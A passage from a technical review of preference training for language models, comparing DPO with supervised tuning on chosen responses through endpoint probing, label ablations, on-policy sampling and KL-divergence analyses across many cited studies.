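$$\text{chosen half: } \beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\langle g_{\text{end}}, g_w\rangle \qquad\quad \text{rejected half: } -\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\langle g_{\text{end}}, g_l\rangle$$

A positive score means a small step on that half alone would make the final answers more likely. The two scores add up to the score of the whole update.

For example, in the earlier model with one trainable number, DPO preferred No to Never, and the model ended up answering Yes, so Yes is the endpoint. The gradients were 0.5 for No, 1.5 for Never and −1.5 for Yes. Leaving out the shared weight, the chosen half scores −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 and the rejected half scores −(−1.5 × 1.5) = +2.25. All of the push toward Yes therefore came from the rejected half, and the chosen half partly offset it.

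The experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, each trained with SFT on general chat data and then with two passes of DPO on UltraFeedback (β = 0.1). When Pythia was tested on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen half of the training signal accounted for most of the steering at every checkpoint, and the rejected half had no clear effect.

The result was different on prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations collected by Anthropic with similar kinds of requests for help that were not used in the training. Early in the run, the chosen half moved the models toward their final answers and the rejected half moved them away. These effects later reversed, between steps 120 and 150 in Qwen.

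The early pattern is expected if all the answers have much in common. Making a chosen response more likely then also makes the final answers a little more likely, and making a rejected response less likely makes them less likely. The late pattern is stranger, because it requires $g_{\text{end}}$ to have a negative inner product, on average, with the gradients of both responses in a pair, so that making either response more likely would make the final answers less likely. The one-number model behaves the same way when probability moves from both labelled words to Yes, so the late phase may be a form of likelihood displacement on unfamiliar prompts, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

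The switch also appeared when the researchers sampled the endpoints at random instead of always taking the most likely token. It appeared again in a single run of online DPO, in which Qwen wrote both responses before each update and a reward model ranked them. PPO, which also trains on fresh samples, showed no switch, and its negative half worked against the final answers throughout. Fresh sampling therefore can't determine the role of the rejected half.

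Negative-only training gave a different pattern. When the researchers trained two small Llama models with Zhang and colleagues' unlearning loss, which has no term for chosen responses, the downward push moved the models toward their final answers at every checkpoint. The effect of lowering a response's probability thus depends on the rest of the loss, so results from negative-only training may not carry over to DPO.

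The inner product used in endpoint probing is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate only for small steps. The researchers checked it by taking one real gradient step on a copy of the model and measuring the change in the endpoints' likelihood, which matched the estimate almost perfectly. But that check used plain gradient descent, whereas the training runs used AdamW, so the scores describe the gradient of the loss and only approximate the steps taken in training.

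The choice of target matters more. The endpoints are the model's own answers, good or bad, so the half of the update that moves the model toward them isn't necessarily improving it. The whole DPO update naturally points toward the final answers, since training ended there. The split between the halves is more informative, but showing whether the half that moves the model away from those answers does harm takes a separate experiment.

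### Switching off one half

The researchers removed each half of the training signal during the phase when it opposed the final answers. To remove the rejected half, they trained from the SFT checkpoint with only the chosen half, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. To remove the chosen half, they continued training the ordinary DPO model with only the rejected half, starting from step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen. GPT-5.5 then compared the resulting models' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions with those of the SFT model. Both removals lowered the win rate, so each half was useful even while it opposed the final answers.

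The first test is close to an ideal comparison between chosen-only SFT and DPO. It keeps DPO's starting point, data, settings and formula for weighting examples, and drops only the term that lowers the rejected response's probability. The comparison isn't exact because the margin grows more slowly without that term, which keeps the weights on the chosen responses higher than under DPO.

The second test is less surprising because it only trains the model to lower the probability of responses, and earlier work had already found that such training damages a model if it goes on long enough.

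The researchers interpret the opposing half as a regularizer, meaning a restraint that keeps the other half from going too far. They used this idea to design a scheduled version of DPO, which they call controlled DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen}} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 between two preset training steps. At $\lambda_t = 1/2$ the loss is ordinary DPO. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ equals $(1-\lambda_t)/\lambda_t$, so training begins with the chosen half alone and moves toward the rejected half alone. For Qwen, the transition ran from step 100 to step 200, so the two halves had equal weight at step 150, about when the halves changed roles in the probing experiment.

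Controlled DPO beat ordinary DPO on all three models tested, and the gain didn't depend on one particular schedule. On Qwen3-1.7B, alternative schedules won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 72.1% for ordinary DPO. On Llama3-8B, they won 69.5% to 77.5%, compared with 67.1%.

These gains seem to conflict with the removal tests, because the schedule for Qwen also leaves out the rejected half for the first 100 steps. Both results could hold if the resulting drop in performance is temporary. The removal tests scored the models at the end of the early phase, while the scheduled runs then trained against the rejected responses. The schedule also doubles the weight on whichever half is active, which the removal tests did not do. If the drop is temporary, developers can postpone the rejected half without losing its benefit.

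The size of the gain is less certain, because the win rates are not corrected for length. The late phase also weights the rejected term more heavily than the chosen one, which is risky. Yang and colleagues' model produced unreadable text when the rejected term was only 5% heavier, although in their experiment the imbalance lasted for the whole run.

### Swapping, shuffling and dropping the labels

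*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* contains the most complete set of controls, using the task of detecting injected thoughts. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B started at −11.5 (detections minus false alarms), so it claimed to notice an injected thought more often when there was none than when there was one.

The experimenters trained a separate model from this checkpoint for each row of the table below, except the rows for the run that started from the base model and for the two official checkpoints, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on its full data. They trained each of these models for one pass over the same 5,000 pairs using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

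| Condition | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | nothing | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| Margin loss plus KL penalty | replaces the DPO formula | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without reference model | removes the anchor | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | uses the full training run | +9.8 ± 0.5 |
| DPO on the base model | skips the SFT stage | +8.4 ± 1.4 |
| DPO, shuffled labels | makes the labels random | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
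| Official SFT checkpoint | no preference training | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| SFT on chosen responses | removes the comparison | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on chosen plus KL penalty | keeps an anchor, removes the comparison | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on rejected responses | copies the worse response | −16.2 ± 3.6 |
| DPO, reversed labels | prefers the worse response | −21.8 ± 3.2 |

All five conditions with correctly labelled comparisons scored above +8, with or without a reference model. No other condition scored meaningfully above zero, so the high scores here depended on the comparison.

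The result doesn't depend on DPO's particular formula, since it also holds with the margin loss. This loss penalizes the model until the chosen response's average log-probability per token is at least 1 higher than the rejected one's, and it adds a KL penalty. It has no logistic function or implicit reward. It averages over tokens, so it doesn't directly favor long or short responses.

Shuffling the preference labels tests whether it is enough to raise some responses and lower others. Each pair had a 50% chance of having its labels swapped, so the model trained on the same text with the same loss, but the labels carried no information. The score ended near zero, about 12 points above the starting checkpoint. This gain isn't evidence of ability, because a model that gave the same answer on every trial would also score zero. Reversing every label brought the score down to 36 points below standard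 DPO, so the direction of the preference also matters.

SFT on the rejected responses scored about the same as SFT on the chosen ones, and neither score differed from the starting checkpoint's by much more than the measurement error. Imitating either set of responses failed to produce the ability, though it didn't clearly damage it.

One possible objection is that SFT had no relevant examples to copy. The pairs came from a general-purpose dataset, and DPO scored positively when trained on any one of its eight domains, with a score of +14.9 from multilingual data alone. A task like this favours a method that can change behaviour without examples of it.

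A second experiment partly answers the objection. The experimenters wrote sets of about 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response claimed to have internal states, or something that works like them, and the rejected response denied it. DPO on these pairs improved detection in at least four of five models while false alarms stayed near zero. SFT on the same data did not reproduce the effect, and often made the model claim to detect thoughts indiscriminately.

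Training DPO on correctly labeled comparisons did not always help, however. DPO scored +5.8 with β = 0.01, but −0.3 with β = 0.5, which was no better than with shuffled labels. The experimenters didn't try a similar range of settings for SFT. The replication on Gemma3-27B was also weak. The best of three DPO runs raised the base model's score from −2.7 to +4.6, and the run with β = 0.1 lowered it to −4.9. Google's instruction-tuned version scored +38.2.

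There is also some doubt about what the task measures. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that models only detect and report an irregularity, without representing their own state. This affects what to call the ability, but the score still shows which training methods teach a model to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

On other tasks, SFT can learn more of the information in the preference labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studied whether these labels can pass on a liking for a particular animal, and compared models trained with normal or swapped labels against a control. When the labels are swapped, SFT trains the model to imitate the response it would otherwise have ignored.

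| Training | First animal | Second animal | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, normal labels | 66% | 98% | 72% |
| SFT, swapped labels | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| DPO, normal labels | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| DPO, swapped labels | 2% | 4% | 28% |

SFT fell well below the control's 50% when the labels were swapped, so choosing which response to copy was enough to shift the model in either direction. DPO had a larger effect than SFT for two of the animals, especially with swapped labels, but a smaller effect for the panda. The reported errors correspond to about 50 comparisons per figure, so the small differences are weak evidence.

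### Rejected responses the model would never write

A clearly bad rejected response can still teach the model very little. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) found this in *Rolling With Resistance* while training models for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change habits such as heavy drinking. When a client argues against change, a counsellor can fail by confronting the client or by giving in and dropping the subject.

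At first, the rejected responses were scripts that another language model had written while playing a bad counsellor. DPO learned to rank the pairs, with its implicit reward correct almost 80% of the time, but the trained Qwen3-8B behaved much as before. A judge model compared its replies with the starting model's on whether they kept working toward the session's goal and whether they respected the client's autonomy. Training against confrontational scripts gave win rates of 0.48 on the goal and 0.54 on autonomy, and training against capitulating scripts gave 0.48 and 0.50. None of these differs reliably from the 0.5 expected of an unchanged model.

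Behaviour changed only after the researchers added the model's own failed replies. Training against confrontation then gave win rates of 0.40 for the goal and 0.61 for autonomy. They argue that the model already avoided the scripted replies, so DPO could widen the margin by making those replies even less likely, without affecting what the model wrote. The squeezing effect supports this explanation, since the probability taken from an unlikely token goes mostly to the most likely one. The evaluation always used the most likely token, so raising its probability further would not have changed the reply.

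The settings changed along with the data, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The scripted runs made one pass with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and β = 0.1, while the later runs made three passes at twice that rate with β = 0.5. According to an appendix to the paper, the same null result came from too small an update.

Later runs on the same model give better evidence, because they held the settings fixed and drew the chosen responses from a shared pool.

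| Qwen3-8B | Keeps the goal alive | Respects autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO against an even mixture | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The gain in autonomy appears only when the rejected responses include confrontation. Neither SFT nor DPO against capitulation produces it, so the rejected responses must be responsible for most of it. As expected, the share of the model's replies with directive phrases such as "you should" also fell, from 31% to 22%. Before training, Qwen3-8B confronted clients in 35% of its sampled replies and capitulated in only 8.5%, which fits the idea that DPO can correct more when the model often makes the mistake in question.

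Chen, Shen and Tang also attribute the loss of goal persistence to preference optimization, but in their table SFT lowered persistence even more, to 0.35, without using any rejected responses. The chosen replies may instead cause the loss by teaching a softer manner. If so, training against capitulation might appear to have no effect because its rejected replies, which abandon the goal, offset the effect of the chosen ones. The experiment is also small, with 499 to 996 pairs in each main training set and 142 test prompts from counselling transcripts. An instruction in the prompt improved autonomy more than any of the training did.

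Rejected responses sampled from the model also helped in a task with a more objective score. In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to locate objects in satellite images, pairing the model's best and worst sampled answers. On images and queries with added noise, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 58.2% with chosen-only SFT and to 64.4% with DPO, although the DPO run also included a small supervised term. Imitation thus accounted for more than half of DPO's improvement, with the rest coming from the comparison with rejected answers.

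The value of a rejected answer can depend on the model. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected answers in DPO runs on medical exam questions. DPO did worse than SFT by 8 points on Phi-3-mini and 14 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.2-3B it scored 64% against SFT's 57%. The paper's explanation is that a model learns little from a random wrong answer if it already has strong expectations about the right one, and that Llama had the weakest expectations of the three.

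The training loss is consistent with this. Around step 400 it fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen, so the average weight $\sigma(-h)$ was at most about 0.06 and 0.03, down from 0.5 at the start, and the pairs had almost stopped affecting the model. But the loss then rose, which suggests that unstable training may explain part of the deficit.

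## When the best responses are rare under the starting model

How much a model learns from a rejected response may also depend on how far training has to move the model. Tajwar and colleagues tested this in April 2024, in the first broad study to treat the negative gradient as a separate variable. They concluded that DPO has its largest advantage over chosen-only SFT when the best responses are rare under the starting model, and that SFT can do as well when they are common. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Work from 2025 and 2026 has supported some of their conclusions and contested others.

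### Three differences between methods

Tajwar and colleagues sorted methods by their use of on-policy sampling, sample reuse and a negative gradient. With on-policy sampling, the model keeps writing new responses during training and a reward model scores them. With sample reuse, a method takes more than one training step on the same response.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
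|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO and IPO | no | – | yes |
| Chosen-only SFT | no | – | no |
| Offline best-of-N, offline reward-weighted regression | no | – | no |
| Online best-of-N, online reward-weighted regression | yes | yes | no |

Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt and runs SFT on the one with the highest reward. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) runs SFT on all of them, with positive weights that grow exponentially with reward. Neither method trains the model to make a response less likely. REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, weights each response by its reward minus the batch average, so a below-average response gets a negative weight. Reinforcement learning therefore has a negative gradient even when nobody has labelled a response as rejected.

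### Ten-token answers

The first experiments used a bandit problem, a one-step task with an exactly known reward. The prompt was a single token, and the response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Each token had a reward between 0 and 1, and the response's reward was their average. The model was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters.

The starting model most often produces tokens numbered around 15. One reward function peaks at token 70, which the model rarely produces, and the other at token 20, which it produces often. By the formula for the starting distribution, token 20 is about eight times as likely as token 70. If the model draws its tokens independently, ten 20s in a row are about a billion times as likely as ten 70s.

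In the offline comparison, every method learned from a fixed set of ten samples per prompt, all from the starting model. Best-of-N and RWR used no negative gradient, while IPO did. The fourth method was best-of-N with an added term that pushes down the other nine samples:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \beta \sum_{j \neq \text{best}} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

Here β, usually 1, is the weight on the added unlikelihood-style term. That term has no minimum, so Tajwar and colleagues applied it only while a response's probability was above a threshold.

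IPO achieved higher reward than best-of-N and RWR under both reward functions, but its lead over RWR was smaller when the reward peaked at the common token. Adding the push-down term to best-of-N greatly increased its reward in both cases, bringing it close to IPO's. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO when the best token was common.

The two versions of best-of-N give the cleanest test of the negative gradient in the study. They start from the same model, use the same samples and raise the best response in the same way. Tajwar and colleagues searched ten learning rates for each experiment and ran five seeds. The models with a negative gradient moved further from the starting model, but the learning-rate search gave plain best-of-N a chance to move further too. The effect may differ in size for ordinary pairs, because each prompt here has nine responses to push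 down and only one to raise.

### Training models to write less

The next experiments used language models and rewards that depended only on response length. In Min Length, shorter responses earned higher rewards, so the best responses were much shorter than what the model usually wrote. Skew Length used the same reward, but 95% of the responses in its data were cut to short lengths and the other 5% were ordinary samples. In Mode Length, the best response was close to the average length of 203 tokens.

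DPO clearly beat chosen-only SFT in Min Length and Skew Length, and the methods performed about the same in Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the tasks exaggerate it. The ideal length in Min Length is zero, so a method can never overshoot, and aggressive movement always helps. The bandit doesn't have this problem, since tokens on both sides of 70 get less reward. In Mode Length, the starting model was already near the target, so no method had much to gain. Pan and colleagues instead attribute ties between the two methods to the quality of the chosen responses.

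### AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback

For a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues sampled two answers per AlpacaFarm prompt from Pythia-1.4B and labelled them with AlpacaFarm's reward model of human preferences. They also trained Mistral-7B, already tuned on chat data written by GPT-3.5, on UltraFeedback and scored the results with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. In both cases DPO raised the average reward well above the starting model's, and much more than chosen-only SFT did. They plotted these gains but didn't report exact numbers.

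The hyperparameter search favored DPO. It covered five learning rates and four values of β for DPO, but only four learning rates for chosen-only SFT, the highest of which was half of DPO's highest. The judges were learned reward models, which may share the usual bias toward longer responses. In AlpacaFarm, the same kind of model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

These runs also don't test the claim about rare responses, because Tajwar and colleagues didn't vary how common good responses were. They assumed that the best responses were far from the starting model, citing evidence that preference labels favor much longer answers. The evidence for the claim about distance therefore comes from the bandit and length tasks.

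### Adding fresh samples

Tajwar and colleagues then varied how old the samples were when the model trained on them. Fresher samples gave higher rewards in the bandit, Min Length, Skew Length and AlpacaFarm, and made little difference in Mode Length. Reusing each sample for eight steps worked about as well for PPO as using it for one, probably because PPO filters out samples that have become too unlike the current model's output. Best-of-N, which has no such filter, improved with two steps per sample but got worse with many more.

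They also built on-policy versions of DPO and IPO, in which the model generates several responses and a reward model ranks them to form new preference pairs. The table gives final results with the reported spread. The bandit column uses the reward that peaks at the rare token, on which the starting model would average less than 0.06.

| Method | Bandit reward (higher is better) | Min Length, tokens (lower is better) | Skew Length, tokens (lower is better) |
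|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

In the bandit, both methods that combine fresh samples with a negative gradient beat the methods that have only one of them, so each property adds to the benefit of the other. In Min Length, offline DPO already wrote one-token answers, and fresh samples only made training faster (0.4 hours instead of 1.3). The combination looks strongest in Skew Length, where on-policy DPO stands out, but PPO also has both properties and did no better than on-policy RWR. The spreads are too wide to separate the other methods.

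Fresh samples help, which is surprising because the reward model that scores them learned from the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers an explanation for tasks in which judging an answer is easier than writing one. A simple reward model is then relatively easy to learn, and on-policy training only has to search among the models that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches among all models directly.

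### A limit on what imitation can reach

Simple arithmetic explains much of the pattern. Suppose a model writes the best response with probability $p$, and the chosen response in each pair is the better of two samples. The best response is then chosen unless both samples miss it, so its frequency among the chosen responses is

$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$$

Chosen-only SFT trains the model to match the distribution of chosen responses. If each chosen response is the better of two samples from the starting model, this can at most double the probability $p$ of the best response. When $p$ is 0.001, a perfect fit raises it to about 0.002, while choosing the best of ten samples would raise it to about 0.01. When $p$ is 0.6, a perfect fit already raises it to 0.84, so no other method can add more than 0.16.

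DPO doesn't have this ceiling. The best response wins every pair it appears in, so the loss keeps falling as its margin grows. The rejected responses therefore contribute more when $p$ is small, provided the data includes the best response or something similar to it.

Sampling new pairs from the updated model after each round of SFT also raises the ceiling. If SFT fits the chosen responses perfectly, each round nearly doubles a small probability. Ten rounds would raise the best response's probability from 0.001 to 0.64 without any negative gradient.

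The argument applies when the starting model writes both responses, as in the bandit and AlpacaFarm. It can't explain DPO's lead on UltraFeedback, where stronger models wrote many of the chosen responses.

### Covering every good response or settling on a few

Tajwar and colleagues explain their results by the difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives. A mode is a peak in a distribution, and there can be several because quite different responses to a prompt may all be good. A mode-covering objective trains the model to give each of them its share of probability, while a mode-seeking one trains it to concentrate probability on some of them.

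The standard example is the direction of the KL divergence. If $q$ is the target distribution and $p$ the model, likelihood training minimizes the forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. Substituting the expression for the reward into the RLHF objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so RLHF minimizes the reverse version. Both versions reach zero only when the model matches the target, but they take different routes. With an independent score for each response, a gradient step changes the scores in proportion to

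$$\text{forward: } q - p \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p\left[\log \frac{q}{p} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

For example, suppose two responses are equally good, but the model writes one of them more often.

| | Good, more common | Good, less common | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Target probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Change in score, forward KL | +0.15 | +0.35 | −0.50 |
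| Change in score, reverse KL | +0.36 | +0.23 | −0.59 |

The forward step mostly raises the probability of the less common response, which is further from its target. The reverse step favors the more common response and lowers the probability of the poor response more than the forward step does. Tajwar and colleagues argue that this lets mode-seeking methods move probability onto good responses faster, even if the model could eventually match the target exactly.

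But the same formulas give the opposite result when the best response is very rare, which is the most important case for the theory to explain. Suppose a model has two possible responses, and the better one has a probability of 0.001 and a target probability of 0.9. The forward step raises its score by 0.9, but the reverse step raises it by only 0.009, because a reverse update is proportional to the current probability. Tajwar and colleagues' theorem about two equally likely responses requires the probability of those responses to be above a threshold, which excludes this case.

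Recent papers report the same weakness. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which studies training a small model to match a larger one, notes that reverse KL may struggle to recover kinds of answer that the small model omits. *SAGE* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty concentrates probability on already common responses and suppresses those the reference model rarely gives. If two correct answers earn the same reward and start at odds of 9 to 1, the optimum of this objective keeps those odds.

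The distribution that SFT fits therefore explains its trouble with rare responses better than the direction of the KL divergence does. Tajwar and colleagues' own proof shows that offline supervised methods fit a reweighted version of the distribution that supplied the data. If the starting model supplied the data, the best responses are still rare after reweighting. SFT on samples from the ideal distribution would quickly make them more likely.

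Researchers also disagree about whether DPO is mode-seeking. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, showed that DPO corresponds to minimizing forward KL. They argue that when a model can't represent the target exactly, DPO spreads probability between the peaks, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on the main ones. *Cal-DPO* (2024) also treats DPO's loss as a forward KL, though one with negative gradients. Both results concern what the loss approximates, whereas Tajwar and colleagues were describing the speed of individual steps, so "mode-seeking" has two meanings here.

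The classical intuition is even less reliable for the penalty that holds a model near its reference. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared the two directions of KL as limits on each PPO update and found that forward KL gave smoother training but lower final performance. GX-Chen (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the penalty also changes the target. With a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions tend to produce targets with little diversity, regardless of the algorithm used to optimize for them.

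### What the lemma guarantees

Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that DPO doesn't minimize reverse KL. They connect it to mode-seeking through a separate result, Lemma 6.2, which compares an update that pushes down a rejected response with one that doesn't. With the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ from before, the push-down term adds to the margin in proportion to

$$\|g_l\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

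The inner product averages to zero over responses sampled from the model, because SFT on a model's own samples changes nothing on average. The squared length stays positive, so at least one response must make the whole expression positive. Training the model to make that response less likely widens the margin.

This proves that a useful rejected response always exists, but not that a dataset contains it. The lemma's second, stronger part shows that if the inner product is zero or negative, pushing the rejected response down also leaves the chosen one more likely than SFT would. But Chen and colleagues found that the two gradients usually have a positive cosine in real models, in which case the push-down term makes the chosen response less likely than SFT would.

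The one-number model that preferred No to Never shows both outcomes. An SFT step lowered the margin by 0.5, while a DPO step, which also uses the rejected response, raised it by 1.0 but made No less likely.

The lemma compares only one chosen response with one rejected response, so it also doesn't show that a method will concentrate on a few good responses. For that claim, Tajwar and colleagues rely on what amounts to the squeezing effect, but when the best response is rare, this effect moves most of the freed probability to other responses.

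### Chosen responses the model would almost never write

Rare responses can also be a problem for DPO. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucinations in models that process images, argues that DPO can't learn a chosen response that the reference model would never generate. According to the paper, the implicit reward goes to infinity as the reference probability approaches zero, which removes the gradient.

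At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of one half, however unlikely its chosen response is. After that, the weight depends on how much the two responses' probabilities have changed relative to the starting model, so it can shrink to a small fraction of its initial value long before a rare response becomes common. Suppose training raises the chosen response's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ while the rejected one's stays fixed. At β = 0.1, the gap in implicit rewards is already 2.3 and the weight has fallen to 0.09, though the model would still almost never write the chosen response.

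One remedy is to train on pairs the model wrote itself, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that this helps some models and not others. They ran DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses (off-policy) or the model's own (on-policy), and used the same prompts and the same preference model to label both sets. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

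| Starting model | Before | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after off-policy DPO | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The changes for the two smallest models are too small to mean much, but the reversal in Zephyr is large. Good responses are presumably rarest under weak models, so Tajwar and colleagues would expect on-policy sampling to help those models most. Yet Zephyr gained more at first from other models' responses.

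Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. Pairs written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's, raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points in the first round, but by 8.6 in the second. To choose between sources, Sun and colleagues use the preference model to compare the two sets of responses, and pick the source whose responses win more often. This method picked the more effective source in eight of nine cases across Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2.

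The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tajwar and colleagues sampled continually during training, whereas Sun and colleagues sampled once per round. One round of samples from a weak model contains few good responses, while a stronger model can supply them immediately. Tajwar and colleagues had also noted that on-policy training needs preference data with broader coverage than the starting model's output. Sun and colleagues didn't test chosen-only SFT, so their results address where pairs should come from but not whether the rejected responses are useful.

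### Separating fresh samples from rejected ones

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) crossed the same two properties but measured how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods and tracked its scores on unrelated benchmarks.

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | SFT | SimPO |
| Fresh samples | SFT on the model's own correct answers | GRPO |

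SimPO is similar to DPO but uses no reference model, and GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method similar to PPO. The two methods that used fresh samples behaved alike, reaching the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT with less forgetting and a smaller departure from the starting model. SimPO behaved much like SFT. The negative gradient made no visible difference, with or without fresh samples.

They also explain why fresh samples help. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the closest to the model in KL divergence is the model's own output with the incorrect answers removed. SFT on answers from another source may pull the model much further away. In a small image-classification task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize this distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to fresh samples.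 It found that SFT greatly reduced forgetting when the responses were regenerated at every epoch, but not when the initial model generated them only once.

These findings don't contradict Tajwar and colleagues' bandit results, because a negative gradient can help a model reach rare responses without affecting what it forgets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the four-way comparison shows that negative gradients have no discernible effect on generalization, but one chemistry task can't support so broad a claim. SimPO's wrong answers also came from another model, and a model may learn little from mistakes it wouldn't make, as DPO against scripted counselling replies had shown. The comparison between GRPO and SFT on correct answers avoids this problem because the model wrote all the wrong answers itself.

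## When supervised tuning on the preferred responses matches DPO

In Tajwar and colleagues' Mode Length task, SFT on only the chosen responses matched DPO because the starting model was already near the target. SFT can also match DPO when the model still has a lot to learn. Pan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proved that one form of DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

### Rejected responses from the model being trained

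The proof concerns a kind of online DPO. People or a stronger model write the chosen responses before training, and these stay fixed. The model being trained generates new rejected responses at every step. No judge compares the two, so the model's response always counts as rejected, even when it is better.

The average DPO gradient over such pairs is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim \pi_w,\; y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sigma(-h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

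where $h$ is again the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. At the start of training $h$ is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half. The rejected half of the update is then proportional to the average gradient of log-probability over the model's own responses, and that average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

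The three responses A, B and C from earlier, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, illustrate the cancellation. A step that lowers A's probability changes A's score by −0.8, and a step that lowers B's or C's changes A's score by +0.2. The model writes A one time in five, so the average change in A's score is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The same holds for the scores of B and C. Each rejected sample makes some response less likely, but over many samples these changes average to zero, leaving only the effect of SFT on the chosen responses.

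Once training has moved the model, $h$ is no longer zero. Pan and colleagues handle this by replacing $\sigma(-h)$ with its straight-line approximation, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{h}{4}$. Because the two responses are independent, the rejected response's gradient multiplied by the chosen response's reward still averages to zero. Multiplied by its own implicit reward, it averages to $\beta$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. The result, their Theorem 4.5, is

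$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss and the second penalizes drift. At β = 0.1 the penalty has a weight of only 0.05, so the objective is SFT with weak regularization.

The theorem treats the weight on the chosen responses as a constant, equal to one half plus a small correction. Pan and colleagues expect the correction to be positive, but it is negative on average when training succeeds, because training raises the chosen response's implicit reward above the rejected one's. The weight also varies between responses and is lower for those the model has already made much more likely. To first order, this variation restrains the model about as much as the KL penalty does.

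For a perfectly flexible model, there is a way to find the end point without the approximation. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_l$ in the formula for DPO's minimizer and solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_w(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

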